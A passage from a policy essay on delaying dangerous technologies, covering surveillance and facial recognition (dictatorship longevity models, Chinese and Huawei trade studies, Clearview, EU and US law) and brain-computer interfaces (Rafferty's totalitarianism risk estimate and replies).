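The cases aren't a random sample either. AI Impacts set out to find technologies that people had resisted, so its list contains few failed attempts. A list of failures would include Szilard's first appeal in 1939, and could make delay look hopeless. To estimate how often delays hold, researchers would need a list of serious attempts chosen without regard to outcome. AI Impacts also lists many possible cases it has not investigated, including human genetic engineering, airships and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. Some of these technologies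 may have failed for ordinary commercial reasons.

Deliberate delays have no control group, so nobody can check whether a dangerous bacterium would have escaped in the 1970s without the moratorium. Historians can compare countries, such as France and Italy on nuclear power, but the countries differ in other ways, and one country's delay affects the others. Even this comparison isn't possible for a danger that would spread worldwide, because every country would be exposed.

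Successes are also hard to see. Suppose a technology has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster if introduced immediately, and a successful delay would cut that to 2 percent. Disaster is unlikely either way, so someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that the delay had worked should raise that to only about 52 percent if no disaster follows. A delay that prevents the first step of a research programme may leave no record. Failures can be just as hard to see. The world learned the full extent of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after defectors described it.

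Most clear examples of restraint come from small fields with few leading laboratories, or involve benefits that no single company could capture. Advanced AI has neither feature. Korzekwa adds that inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant early in its construction, whereas a data centre training a dangerous AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. The recombinant DNA moratorium is therefore reasonable evidence that scientists can pause for several months to work out precautions, but poor evidence that rival companies and governments would wait ten years.

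The cryptographic case could eventually provide better evidence than the older ones. Once the vulnerable systems have switched, Anthropic and OpenAI could publish the dates of their discoveries. Researchers could then compare those dates with other laboratories' records to see whether anyone else found the weaknesses during the wait and how many systems had switched by then.

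## Surveillance technology

Surveillance technology lets governments and companies find out where people are, what they do and whom they meet. It includes cameras, phone tracking, facial recognition and programs that search the records these tools create. One reason to delay better surveillance is that it might let a dictatorship last for centuries. But it might also be the only way to stop a small group from killing millions of people, which is a reason to develop it sooner.

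### How dictatorships end

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) considers whether a totalitarian government, one that tries to control every part of its subjects' lives, could last. In a summary of the chapter on the website Econlib (2005), he points out that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives.

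According to *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), by the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, even the most successful totalitarian regimes rarely survive more than a few decades. Resistance at home, war or a change of leader usually brings them down.

Surveillance is most useful against resistance, because people planning a revolt have to find each other and communicate. It can also expose officers plotting a coup. It does little to stop a foreign army, and it can't keep a dictator alive. It also can't easily reveal whether a seemingly loyal successor privately wants reform, though brain scanning might one day. Caplan therefore worries about surveillance in combination with other changes, such as longer-lived leaders and a world government with no foreign rivals.

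Autocrats now lose power more often through popular pressure than through coups and assassinations. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* reports that coups and assassinations accounted for 70 percent of autocrats' exits in an average year between 1960 and 1989, while elections, term limits, revolts and other popular pressure accounted for 25 percent. Between 1990 and 2021, the share from coups and assassinations fell to 25 percent and the share from popular pressure rose to 68 percent. These figures count leaders who left office, and a regime often survives its leader. Still, surveillance seems best suited to preventing exits through popular pressure, which are now the most common kind.

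To see how much surveillance technology could lengthen a dictatorship, suppose that each year the regime has a 2 percent chance of falling to resistance, a 1 percent chance of falling in a war and a 1 percent chance of ending in a succession crisis.

| What changes | Yearly chance of ending | Average duration | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 25 years | 2% |
| Surveillance prevents nine tenths of successful revolts | 2.2% | 45 years | 11% |
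| The regime also has no foreign rivals | 1.2% | 83 years | 30% |
| It also avoids nine tenths of succession crises | 0.3% | 333 years | 74% |

In this example, surveillance alone nearly doubles the regime's life, but the chance of it lasting a thousand years is still less than one in a billion. With all three changes, that chance rises to about one in twenty. Lock-in requires a government to block almost every way its rule could end, so the danger from surveillance depends heavily on what else the government can do.

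On Econlib (2008), Caplan quotes his own estimate of a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 percent, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Neither estimate deserves much confidence, since nobody has observed a stable totalitarian world. Caplan also warns that people who want a world government to protect humanity from other catastrophes could help bring about global totalitarianism.

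### The case for building surveillance early

Bostrom has made the opposite argument since 2002. *Existential Risks* recommends surveillance because it makes dangerous technologies easier to regulate. In a note, Bostrom concedes that dictators could use it too, and favours the writer David Brin's idea of two-way transparency, in which citizens can also watch the agencies that watch them. The paper also describes how advanced surveillance might protect a repressive world government from revolt and hold humanity back permanently. Bostrom considered such outcomes much less likely than a sudden disaster that kills everyone, which helps explain why he favoured surveillance on balance.

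In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object. Physics happens not to allow this, but nobody knew that in advance. A future discovery in biology might be as easy to misuse.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, the world can't reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. Devastation means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over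 a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

Bostrom finds it plausible that, in a world where weapons of mass destruction are easy to make, more than one person in a million would commit mass murder and no punishment would deter them. That is over 8,000 people today. If police stopped 99.9 percent of them, about eight would remain, each able to destroy a city or worse. He concludes that only extremely reliable "preventive policing" could protect civilization from such weapons.

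He illustrates what this might involve with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can talk to the wearer or dispatch the police. This would cost $140 a person each year, or about 1 percent of the world's income. False alarms might also be manageable. If the software wrongly flagged one wearer in 10,000 each day and each check took ten minutes, about 17,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could handle the checks.

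Bostrom argues that delaying a surveillance system until somebody discovers an easily made weapon could leave too little time. A reliable system would take years to build, while the warning might come only days or hours before the first attack. Governments might therefore have to build the system beforehand and keep it mostly switched off.

He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a bad government could switch on. The safeguards he suggests include requiring several independent bodies to approve each use and showing officials only the information they need. He also argues that a careful project in calm times could lower the risk of dictatorship if it replaced a hasty one in a crisis, and that even if it raised that risk, the protection might be worth it. He doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers overall.

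The argument supports universal surveillance only against weapons that almost anyone could make from common materials. When a weapon requires rare equipment, watching the equipment is enough. Bostrom also thinks that stronger domestic control might worsen conflict between states, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their people. Against a weapon that could kill billions, the system would have to cover every country, which would require something close to the world government that Caplan fears.

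### Why the political conditions at arrival matter

The danger of a lasting dictatorship is a state risk, because in any year that a government has powerful surveillance, its leaders may turn it against their opponents. If they can then make their rule permanent, a single bad government is enough to cause a lasting dictatorship. It therefore matters who is in power when the technology becomes good enough to keep them there.

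Suppose a country has a 30 percent chance of being a dictatorship when powerful surveillance arrives, and a dictatorship that gets it has a 20 percent chance of becoming permanent. The risk of permanent dictatorship is then 6 percent. If democracy spreads during a ten-year delay and the chance of dictatorship at arrival falls to 20 percent, the risk falls to 4 percent. If democracy is in decline and that chance rises to 40 percent, the same delay raises the risk to 8 percent.

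Recent political trends are unfavourable. The V-Dem Institute, which rates countries' political institutions, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024, with 72 percent of the world's people living in autocracies. Anyone who wants to delay surveillance technology until politics improves needs a reason to expect the trend to reverse. A better reason to wait might be a specific reform that a country could finish during the delay, such as a privacy law or an independent court.

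### Facial recognition and protest in China

The most detailed evidence on whether surveillance helps an authoritarian government comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of local unrest, government purchases of facial recognition and new software from its suppliers. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*, they catalogued 9,267 instances of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and examined nearly 3 million government contracts. About 28,000 of these were between security agencies and facial recognition companies. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

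Local governments bought more facial recognition technology after protests. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), security agencies' purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as fast economic growth, might have caused both, so Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the variation in unrest that local weather helped to predict. Rain may keep protesters at home, but the police have no other obvious reason to let it affect their purchases of facial recognition. The estimated effect was then larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

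The researchers could not test whether the purchases worked by comparing places with more and less facial recognition, because places with more unrest were the ones buying it. Instead they measured how much unrest rose when the weather favoured protest. In prefectures with one standard deviation more facial recognition, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the weather's effect was about half as large as elsewhere. Cameras without facial recognition didn't reduce the effect.

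AI systems bought by schools, hospitals and public banks made no difference to unrest, so the result probably doesn't just reflect competent local government. But the published margin of error for facial recognition alone is wide, ranging from almost no effect to a reduction of about half.

The purchases also helped the industry. Two years after its first security contract from a place with recent unrest, a company was producing about 49 percent more software than it otherwise would have. Some of the extra software was for commercial customers, and the company also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that other companies lost out. They describe a cycle in which spending on repression funds innovation that makes repression easier, although most of the new products they counted were small improvements.

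This cycle undermines the hope that an autocracy will fall behind because it stifles inventors. An autocratic government is an especially good customer for surveillance technology because it both pays for the technology and supplies the data that developers need.

### Which governments import surveillance

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, in which companies from 36 countries sold surveillance AI to buyers in 136. China had the most export deals, with 250, followed by the United States with 215. That lead is modest, but China's advantage in surveillance AI looks larger next to its exports of other advanced technologies, such as robots and genetic products.

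Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China, averaging 2.2 Chinese deals each, compared with 1.6 for strong democracies. American companies averaged 2.4 deals with each strong democracy and 0.8 with each country in the other group. Strong democracies also bought more surveillance AI in total, at about 18 deals each compared with 8.5. The claim that autocracies favour the technology therefore refers to how much they buy relative to other advanced imports, and doesn't mean that they buy the most.

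Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more surveillance technology from China in years of domestic unrest. Their purchases had not been rising faster beforehand, which suggests that the unrest prompted the purchases. Strong democracies showed no such pattern. The imports coincided with a broader decline in political institutions, but the cameras may not have caused it, since a government that has decided to crush its opponents may buy cameras and weaken the courts in the same year.

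Carter and Carter studied 153 projects, worth about $1.6 billion, that the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei undertook in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. They used data from countries with no Huawei project to estimate what would have happened in each recipient country without one.

In autocracies, the transfers led to more internet filtering, more internet shutdowns and more monitoring of social media. Each increase was roughly 20 to 25 percent of the gap between the average autocracy and the average democracy. Arrests for online posts rose by about 10 percent of that gap. In democracies, Carter and Carter found no clear or consistent effect. General growth in internet access and telephone lines had no effect on repression, so more people going online doesn't by itself explain the result.

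The two trade studies have different findings about who buys. After accounting for population, income and Chinese aid, Carter and Carter find that autocracies were no more likely than democracies to receive Huawei transfers. This may be because most of the money went to communications equipment, which any poor country might want at a low price. Facial recognition has fewer uses, and a government facing protests has an obvious reason to want it. Dictators could seek out facial recognition in particular and still misuse ordinary telecommunications equipment once they have it.

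How a government uses the equipment seems to depend on who can stop it. In Uganda, Huawei engineers helped the police intercept messages and track the opposition politician Bobi Wine. In Costa Rica, another large recipient, the president quietly set up a unit that collected confidential personal data, then disbanded the unit after prosecutors raided his offices in 2020. Carter and Carter's further analysis suggests that an active civil society, the rule of law and free media offer democracies some protection. Where these are weak, elected governments also tend to monitor social media and shut down the internet. In Zambia, security forces under an elected president used Huawei technology to intercept the encrypted messages of local journalists and to track and arrest them.

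#### What the studies imply about delay

If democracies alone had stopped developing facial recognition in 2015, China would probably still have developed it, because its security agencies were paying for it. Buyers could then have turned to Chinese companies. But Carter and Carter's results suggest that the buyer's institutions matter a great deal, so controlling how governments use a surveillance tool is more important than being first to invent it.

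None of these studies shows that surveillance makes regimes last longer. They measure protests, purchases and digital repression over periods too short to tell. If forty autocracies each had a 4 percent chance of falling in any year, about ten would fall over seven years. If surveillance halved that chance, about five would fall, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Beraja and colleagues say that China does not yet owe its political stability mainly to AI. The evidence justifies fairly serious concern about repression, but the claim that surveillance could lock in a regime still rests mostly on Caplan's reasoning.

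Carter and Carter's measures of repression also come from experts' ratings, since governments hide their repression. Huawei's contracts are often secret too. If some countries in the comparison group had secretly received equipment, the true effect would be larger than the estimate.

### Face search as a test of delay

Facial recognition is also one of the few technologies that large companies have openly held back. In 2011, Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, said the company had built a tool for identifying people from photographs and decided not to release it. Facebook used facial recognition to suggest names for people in its users' photos, but didn't let users search for strangers. Its engineers later built an app that could identify colleagues through a phone's camera, but the company didn't release it.

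Smaller companies were less cautious. In 2016, the Russian company NtechLab released FindFace, which matched photographs of strangers to profiles on the social network VKontakte. Within weeks, people were using it to identify and harass women who had appeared in pornography. NtechLab later supplied software for Moscow's street cameras, and police have used this system to find and detain protesters.

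The American start-up Clearview AI began collecting photographs from public websites in 2017. By January 2020, when the journalist Kashmir Hill revealed its work in *The New York Times*, it had about three billion images, and more than 600 law enforcement agencies had used its search tool. Police could upload a picture of a stranger and get links to other pictures of the same person, often with a name.

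#### What the years of restraint achieved

Russians got a face search tool about five years after Google said it was holding one back, and American police got Clearview's about three years after that. Restraint by Google and Facebook explains at most part of the delay, because researchers also needed time to improve the technology. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the best software failed to find a matching face in 4 percent of searches in 2014 and in 0.2 percent in 2018. A search tool released in 2011 would have worked much less well than Clearview's.

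Those improvements also made restraint by a few large companies less effective. Clearview's founder, Hoan Ton-That, drew on published research and didn't need Google's engineers. Facebook had held back the search tool, but as people kept posting photographs, it went on building the collection that made such a tool powerful. This created an overhang, so once a small company could write the software, it had billions of labelled faces to search.

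Lawmakers made little use of the time. Illinois's law requiring companies to get consent before collecting face data dates from 2008, well before Google's decision. The US Federal Trade Commission published advice on facial recognition in 2012, but Congress passed no law. In 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own agencies from using the technology. Most restrictions aimed at tools like Clearview's came after Hill's article showed what such a tool could do. Because protections came after the danger, the delay postponed both and did little to shorten the protection gap.

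The exception is the European Union's general data protection law, which took effect in 2018 and gives face data special protection. Regulators in France, Italy and Greece each used it to fine Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined the company €30.5 million in 2024. European legislators hadn't written the law with Clearview in mind, but it was already in force when regulators needed it.

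Google and Facebook's restraint limited how far face search spread. They could have offered it to more than a billion people, while Clearview sold mainly to the police. Even now, pointing a phone at a stranger doesn't normally reveal their name. But anyone can pay for PimEyes, a website that searches for faces, and in 2024 two Harvard students connected it to Meta's camera glasses and identified strangers on the street. The large companies' restraint may not last. *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta, Facebook's parent company, was planning to add facial recognition to its glasses.

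The years of restraint therefore gave people some extra privacy, which has value, but left them only slightly better protected afterwards. If Google had published its reasons in detail in 2011 and pressed for a law on collecting face images, the delay might have achieved much more.

### European law and American practice in 2026

The EU's AI Act has banned the untargeted collection of face images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases since February 2025. The ban covers Clearview's method. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

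The Act also bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to look for suspects in certain serious crimes. A member state must first pass a law allowing such uses, and a court or independent authority must approve each one. In an emergency, the police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours.

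These rules leave considerable room for surveillance. They don't apply to national security, and the police can search recorded footage under looser conditions. The software for such searches counts as high-risk under the Act, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. A government that wanted to use the exceptions broadly would already have the cameras.

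The United States has no general federal law on facial recognition. States and cities set their own rules, and much of the enforcement comes through lawsuits. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under Illinois's biometric privacy law, then shut down its photo-tagging system in 2021 and deleted face data on more than a billion people. Clearview agreed in 2022 to stop selling access to its database to most private companies nationwide, but it can still sell to police in most of the country.

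Federal agencies have meanwhile expanded their use of facial recognition. Since 2025, immigration agents have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by photographing their faces in the street. They can do this largely under their own department's policies, while a European police officer would generally need a specific legal basis and approval for a comparable live search.

Some local limits have weakened as well. Virginia largely banned local police from using facial recognition in 2021 and allowed it again, with conditions, the next year. New Orleans relaxed its ban in 2022 but still restricted the police to searching for particular suspects. Officers nonetheless received live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras for about two years, until *The Washington Post* began asking about them in 2025.

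### Delaying surveillance or changing its form

The cameras and the software already exist, so it is too late to delay facial recognition as a capability. Governments can still delay particular uses, such as live identification across a whole city, and they can choose forms of monitoring that are harder to abuse.

#### Monitoring dangerous activities instead of people

Bostrom lists several measures that would protect against specific dangers without watching everyone. Governments could check the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories, track important equipment, and have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs a machine to make it. They could also monitor wastewater for new viruses, which doesn't identify anyone.

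Targeted monitoring greatly strengthens the case for delaying universal surveillance. Suppose misuse of biotechnology carries a 0.1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe, and universal surveillance would prevent 80 percent of that risk. Delaying universal surveillance by ten years then adds 0.8 percentage points of risk, but only 0.2 points if targeted monitoring already prevents 60 percent. If the delay also lowers the chance of a permanent dictatorship by half a percentage point, it is worthwhile only if the targeted monitoring is in place.

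Targeted monitoring would fail against a weapon that anyone could make in a kitchen. Nobody knows whether such a weapon is possible, and this uncertainty is the strongest remaining reason to prepare a broader surveillance system. It doesn't justify building one now, because governments could first find out how much the narrower measures miss.

#### Privacy-preserving monitoring

Some systems can answer a narrow question without revealing the underlying data. SecureDNA, a free service for companies that make DNA, checks orders against a list of dangerous sequences while both the order and the list stay encrypted. The company finds out whether an order is dangerous without showing SecureDNA what a harmless customer is making.

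During the COVID-19 pandemic, Apple and Google designed a system in which phones exchanged random codes over short distances. When someone tested positive, other phones could check whether they had been nearby without sending a list of contacts to the government. Singapore chose a more centralised system and told people it was only for tracing infections. In January 2021, the government acknowledged that police could use the data in criminal investigations. Designing a system so that officials never receive the data is a much stronger safeguard than a promise about how they will use it.

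But a design change can also make a private system more intrusive. In 2021, Apple announced software that would check photos on people's phones against a list of known images of child sexual abuse before the photos were uploaded. Apple would be able to see the matches only after an account had about thirty. The cryptography hid innocent photos well enough, but it couldn't guarantee that the list would stay the same. Critics objected that a government could force Apple to add other images, such as protest posters. Apple abandoned the plan the following year.

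Bostrom's proposal to require several bodies' approval has a similar weakness. If three independent bodies each have a 10 percent chance of coming under the control of an abusive government, the chance that all three do is 0.1 percent. If the same president appoints all three, the chance may be close to 10 percent. The safeguard therefore works best in countries with strong institutions, where abuse is already less likely.

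#### Limits on data

Deleting data protects people even if a later government ignores every rule. If a city keeps camera recordings for a month instead of five years, a new regime inherits about one sixtieth as much footage and can't use it to find out who attended a protest three years ago. Limits on collection protect people even more, since a company can't search photographs it never gathered.

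Data limits give opponents of a hostile government some time to organise or leave before it has a detailed record of them. The cameras can still be abused, because the government can start collecting on its first day in power. Short retention can also make crimes harder to solve, since investigators sometimes need old recordings. A law could let them keep footage of a particular incident and delete the rest.

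#### Export controls

Beraja and colleagues treat surveillance AI as a product whose harm crosses borders. *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI*, a Brookings summary of their work, suggests regulating the trade the way governments regulate other products with global side effects. Carter and Carter found that sales to autocracies increased repression, while sales to democracies had no clear effect. This suggests that controls would do the most good on sales to autocracies, and that basing them on the buyer's institutions would block less of the harmless trade than a general ban would.

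Current controls don't fit this purpose well. In 2019 the United States restricted sales of American technology to Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese surveillance companies, citing the repression of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. The restrictions make it harder for these companies to buy parts, but don't prevent them from selling cameras to other countries. A 2021 EU regulation can require European exporters to get a licence for surveillance products that may contribute to repression. It doesn't apply to Chinese exporters, and their government is unlikely to impose the same requirement.

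The averages in the trade study suggest that autocracies buy a quarter of their surveillance systems from China, so controls by the other exporting countries could affect most of their purchases. But the buyers could switch to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, whose equipment is up to 30 percent cheaper than its competitors'. Controls by democracies would probably raise prices and cause some delay. They would be most effective for parts and services that China can't yet replace.

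### Answers to the five questions

1. The risk comes mainly from having surveillance. It continues for as long as any government with the technology might turn abusive, and possible lock-in makes the political conditions at arrival especially important. Delay also leaves the world exposed for longer to any weapon that only surveillance could stop, though nobody has yet shown that such a weapon is possible.

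2. Waiting has improved the technology more reliably than the laws or the politics. A delay should therefore have a specific purpose, such as passing limits on data before a city switches on live facial recognition. Waiting for the world to become more democratic is a poor plan while the trend runs the other way.

3. Targeted monitoring of biotechnology and privacy-preserving systems should come before general surveillance, because they reduce the need for it. General surveillance would be more dangerous in a world that already had ways to solve a dictator's succession problem.

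4. China is already a leading developer and exporter, so a unilateral delay by democracies can't keep the technology from autocracies. But the usual argument about losing a race is weak here, because most of the harm falls on the people whom a government watches. Cameras in Chengdu don't track anyone in Chicago. A democracy that limits surveillance at home protects its own citizens whatever China does.

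5. Voluntary restraint by large companies held for several years, until smaller ones could build the same tool. Legal limits have lasted better where regulators or courts can impose large penalties, but police have found ways around them, and a new government can repeal them. Limits on collecting and keeping data are the most durable part of a delay, since repealing them doesn't bring back records that nobody kept.

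## Neurotechnology

Neurotechnology records or changes the activity of the nervous system. It includes drugs and brain scanners, but the debate about lasting dictatorship is mostly about brain-computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain, send signals into it, or both. The main argument for delaying these devices is that a government that could read or change thoughts would have less to fear from its own people, and the main argument against is that they are giving paralysed people their speech back.

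### What brain devices can do in 2026

Reading from the brain could expose people's thoughts, and writing to it could change those thoughts. In workshop proceedings, the US National Academies distinguish implants from external devices, often called wearables. The difference matters because an implant requires surgery, while a school or an employer could quickly hand out headbands.

| | Reading | Writing |
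|---|---|---|
| Implants | Turn attempted speech and some imagined speech into words; move cursors and robotic arms | Reduce tremor and seizures, restore some hearing, relieve depression in a few trial patients |
| External devices | Roughly measure drowsiness and attention; decode sentences only with laboratory scanners | Relieve depression in some patients; have weak or brief effects on healthy people |

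Implants that read brain signals have made the clearest progress. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed, received the first implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink in January 2024 and learned to play online chess with it (Harvard Gazette, *Life-changing brain tech, but with a chilling caveat*, 2025). Casey Harrell, who is almost completely paralysed by the motor neuron disease ALS, speaks through another experimental implant (Cassella, *Brain Implant Lets Man With Severe Paralysis Speak in His Own Voice*, 2026). Over nearly two years he communicated more than 1.9 million words at about 56 words a minute (*Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis*, 2026). Two other systems reached 62 and 78 words a minute, although in the original 2023 studies they got about one word in four wrong.

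In September 2026, the company Paradromics announced that the first participant in its trial had used a fully implanted device to answer open-ended questions and talk to her grandchildren on the phone. According to News India Times' *She lost her voice*, when the woman tries to say "p", her mouth can't make the sound, but more than 400 electrodes pick up the pattern of activity in the part of her brain that controls speech. Software identifies the sound and combines sounds into words and sentences. The recordings also let researchers distinguish between attempted speech, imagined speech and listening.

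Imagined speech is closer to private thought. In 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford reported that implants in four people with paralysis could decode sentences they only imagined saying, with up to 74 percent accuracy. The implants also picked up traces of numbers when participants counted silently, although nobody had asked them to imagine the words. The team tested a safeguard that made the decoder ignore imagined speech until the user thought of a password, which it recognised more than 98 percent of the time. The participants had cooperated in training the software, and the experiments covered only thoughts that people put into words.

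Reading brain signals from outside the head is much harder because the skull blurs them. In a 2025 study at Meta, volunteers typed sentences while a scanner measured the magnetic fields of their brains. Software that reconstructed the sentences from these measurements got 32 percent of characters wrong on average, compared with 67 percent when it used scalp electrodes. The scanner weighs about half a tonne and needs a shielded room. Cheap headbands can still be intrusive. In 2019, a primary school in the Chinese city of Jinhua used them to measure pupils' attention, and stopped after a public outcry.

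For decades, doctors have treated Parkinson's disease and tremor with deep brain stimulation, which sends electrical pulses into the brain through implanted wires. In 2021, doctors in San Francisco reported on a woman with severe depression whose implant detected a pattern of brain activity linked to her worst symptoms and responded with a pulse that relieved them. The device could change her mood automatically because her doctors had spent days finding which signals and locations worked in her brain. No existing device can make someone believe a particular claim or feel loyal to a particular leader.

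Better software may close part of the gap between current neurotechnology and the devices people fear. In a 2016 experiment, a paralysed monkey walked again, which *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) credits to programs that decoded its brain activity in real time rather than to better electrodes. Delaying only implants might therefore create an overhang, because decoding software would keep improving until somebody could use it with new hardware.

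### Rafferty's argument about permanent totalitarianism

Rafferty (2020) argues in *A new x-risk factor* that brain-computer interfaces could remove the main internal threats to a totalitarian regime. The government could read people's thoughts to find dissidents before they told anyone about their doubts. It could also write to people's brains, causing pain whenever they had a forbidden thought or making them feel loyal so that the thought never occurred. And it could put implants in captured rebels and use them to find the others.

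Rafferty also argues that such a regime could last indefinitely in a single country, without the world government that Caplan feared. People whose emotions the state controls wouldn't be tempted by life in freer countries, and nuclear weapons would deter an invasion. Ordinary dictators would also have a new reason to seek total control, because it would make them much safer.

Rafferty estimates the risk over the next hundred years by multiplying five probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

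| Factor | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| People develop the dangerous kind of interface and it becomes popular | 70% | 85% |
| Some government uses it to control a large part of its population | 30% | 70% |
| Totalitarianism of this kind spreads to all major powers | 5% | 10% |
| It reaches practically everyone | 90% | 95% |
| It lasts until humanity ends | 90% | 95% |
| All five | 0.85% | 5.4% |

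The lower figure is more than eight times Ord's estimate of 0.1 percent for existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the same period. A commenter pointed out that some other estimates are ten or a hundred times higher, so the comparison depends on which estimate one uses.

Rafferty also compares the 0.85 percent result with Caplan's 5 percent estimate, which comes to about 0.5 percent a century if the risk is spread evenly, and concludes that the devices would almost double the danger. But the 0.85 percent includes the risk from regimes that would have conquered the world and lasted without brain implants. To find how much risk the devices add, one would have to subtract that portion.

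The estimate is also extremely uncertain. Rafferty has only moderate confidence that it is right to within a factor of ten, and high confidence only to within a factor of a hundred, a range from under 0.01 percent to 85 percent. A later journal version, Rafferty (2021), keeps the argument but omits the numbers. The five factors still show where a delay could make a difference.

### Which factors depend on the date

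A delay lowers the first factor only by moving some of the risk past the end of the century. If the 70 percent chance of development is spread evenly over the century, a ten-year delay moves a tenth of that chance into the following decade and lowers the century's total risk to 0.77 percent.

A delay could change the chance that some government adopts the devices. If it halves that chance from 30 to 15 percent, the total falls to about 0.43 percent. That would take a large political improvement, though. Rafferty cites a 2019 count of 54 authoritarian regimes. If each were equally likely to adopt the devices, independently of the others, a 30 percent chance that at least one does so would mean about a 0.7 percent chance for each. The number of such regimes would have to fall to about 25 to halve the 30 percent. A strong international taboo could achieve the same result without any change of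 government, if dictators respected it.

The chance of global spread depends on who leads the field. If democracies wait and an authoritarian state becomes the main supplier, it could sell the devices to its allies and help them stay in power. If this doubles the chance of spread to 10 percent, the increase cancels the gain from halving adoption, and the total returns to 0.85 percent.

| What the delay changes | Total risk |
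|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85% |
| Halves the chance of adoption | 0.43% |
| Halves adoption, but raises the chance of spread by half | 0.64% |
| Halves adoption, but doubles the chance of spread | 0.85% |
| Doubles the chance of spread and improves nothing | 1.7% |

The last two factors depend less on the date. A regime that already controlled every major power could probably reach the remaining people with or without implants. Its survival would depend on whether anyone had found a way to disable the devices. Rafferty suggests cyberattacks, and electromagnetic pulses that would destroy the electronics. Research on either could progress during a delay, but a pulse would also knock out hospitals, and a cyberattack on a brain implant could injure the person it was meant to free.

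### Free states that fall and regimes that never do

Rafferty argues that democracies can still collapse but dictatorships with brain control can't, so every free country would eventually become a dictatorship and stay one, even if no country conquered another.

To test this, let f be the chance that a free country becomes a dictatorship in a given year, and r the chance that a dictatorship becomes free. If both stay constant and r and f aren't both zero, the share of countries that are free tends towards

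r ÷ (r + f)

| Yearly chance that a free country falls (f) | Yearly chance that a dictatorship ends (r) | Long-run share of free countries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 67% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 17% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | Whatever it was when the devices arrived |

Rafferty's scenario is the third row. Starting from the 88 democracies V-Dem counted in 2024, about 53 would be left after a century and 32 after two. If the devices arrived ten years later and the number of democracies stayed the same in the meantime, 56 would be left after the first century. After five centuries, the two cases would differ by less than one country. Delay alone postpones this process without changing how it ends, though the extra years of freedom still matter to the people who live through them.

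The end result depends on r being exactly zero, a very strong assumption. If one such dictatorship in a thousand ended each year, a sixth of the world's countries would still be free in the long run. Commenters on Rafferty's post gave reasons to expect some failures. A dictator can die in an accident or have a change of heart, and the people around the dictator change over the centuries. One commenter could think of no successful revolt without defections from the elite, and argued that even Romania's 1989 revolution, which Rafferty cites as a popular uprising, was mainly a coup. A regime would therefore have to control its own elite permanently, and the people who run the system may refuse implants themselves.

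The date the devices arrive matters most in the last row of the table. If the devices made both kinds of government permanent, each country would keep whatever system it had at that time. As with surveillance, a delay would then help only if democracy spread in the meantime.

### Replies to Rafferty

#### Advanced AI may come first

Carl Shulman replied that colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had looked at brain-computer interfaces every few years in unpublished work, and hadn't found the topic promising enough to pursue heavily. He expects artificial general intelligence to arrive before devices that can read and control people comprehensively, because such devices have to work with living brains, which are hard to experiment on. Rafferty had assumed the devices would come first. A commenter who used to work in the field said that scar tissue forms around implants and weakens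 their signals, which had held the field back for years. Others pointed to newer methods that may avoid this problem, such as electrodes inside blood vessels.

If Shulman is right, delaying neurotechnology makes it even more likely that AI comes first. A dictator with advanced AI might not need brain implants, since AI could run the police and the army without ever becoming disloyal. The delay would then do little to prevent permanent dictatorship. It would help only if the world used AI to build better institutions before the implants arrived.

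Shulman also thought Rafferty's 5 percent estimate for global spread was too low. Nuclear weapons may prevent conquest, but a country ahead in AI or space colonization could outgrow all the others without invading them.

#### Free societies could become more stable too

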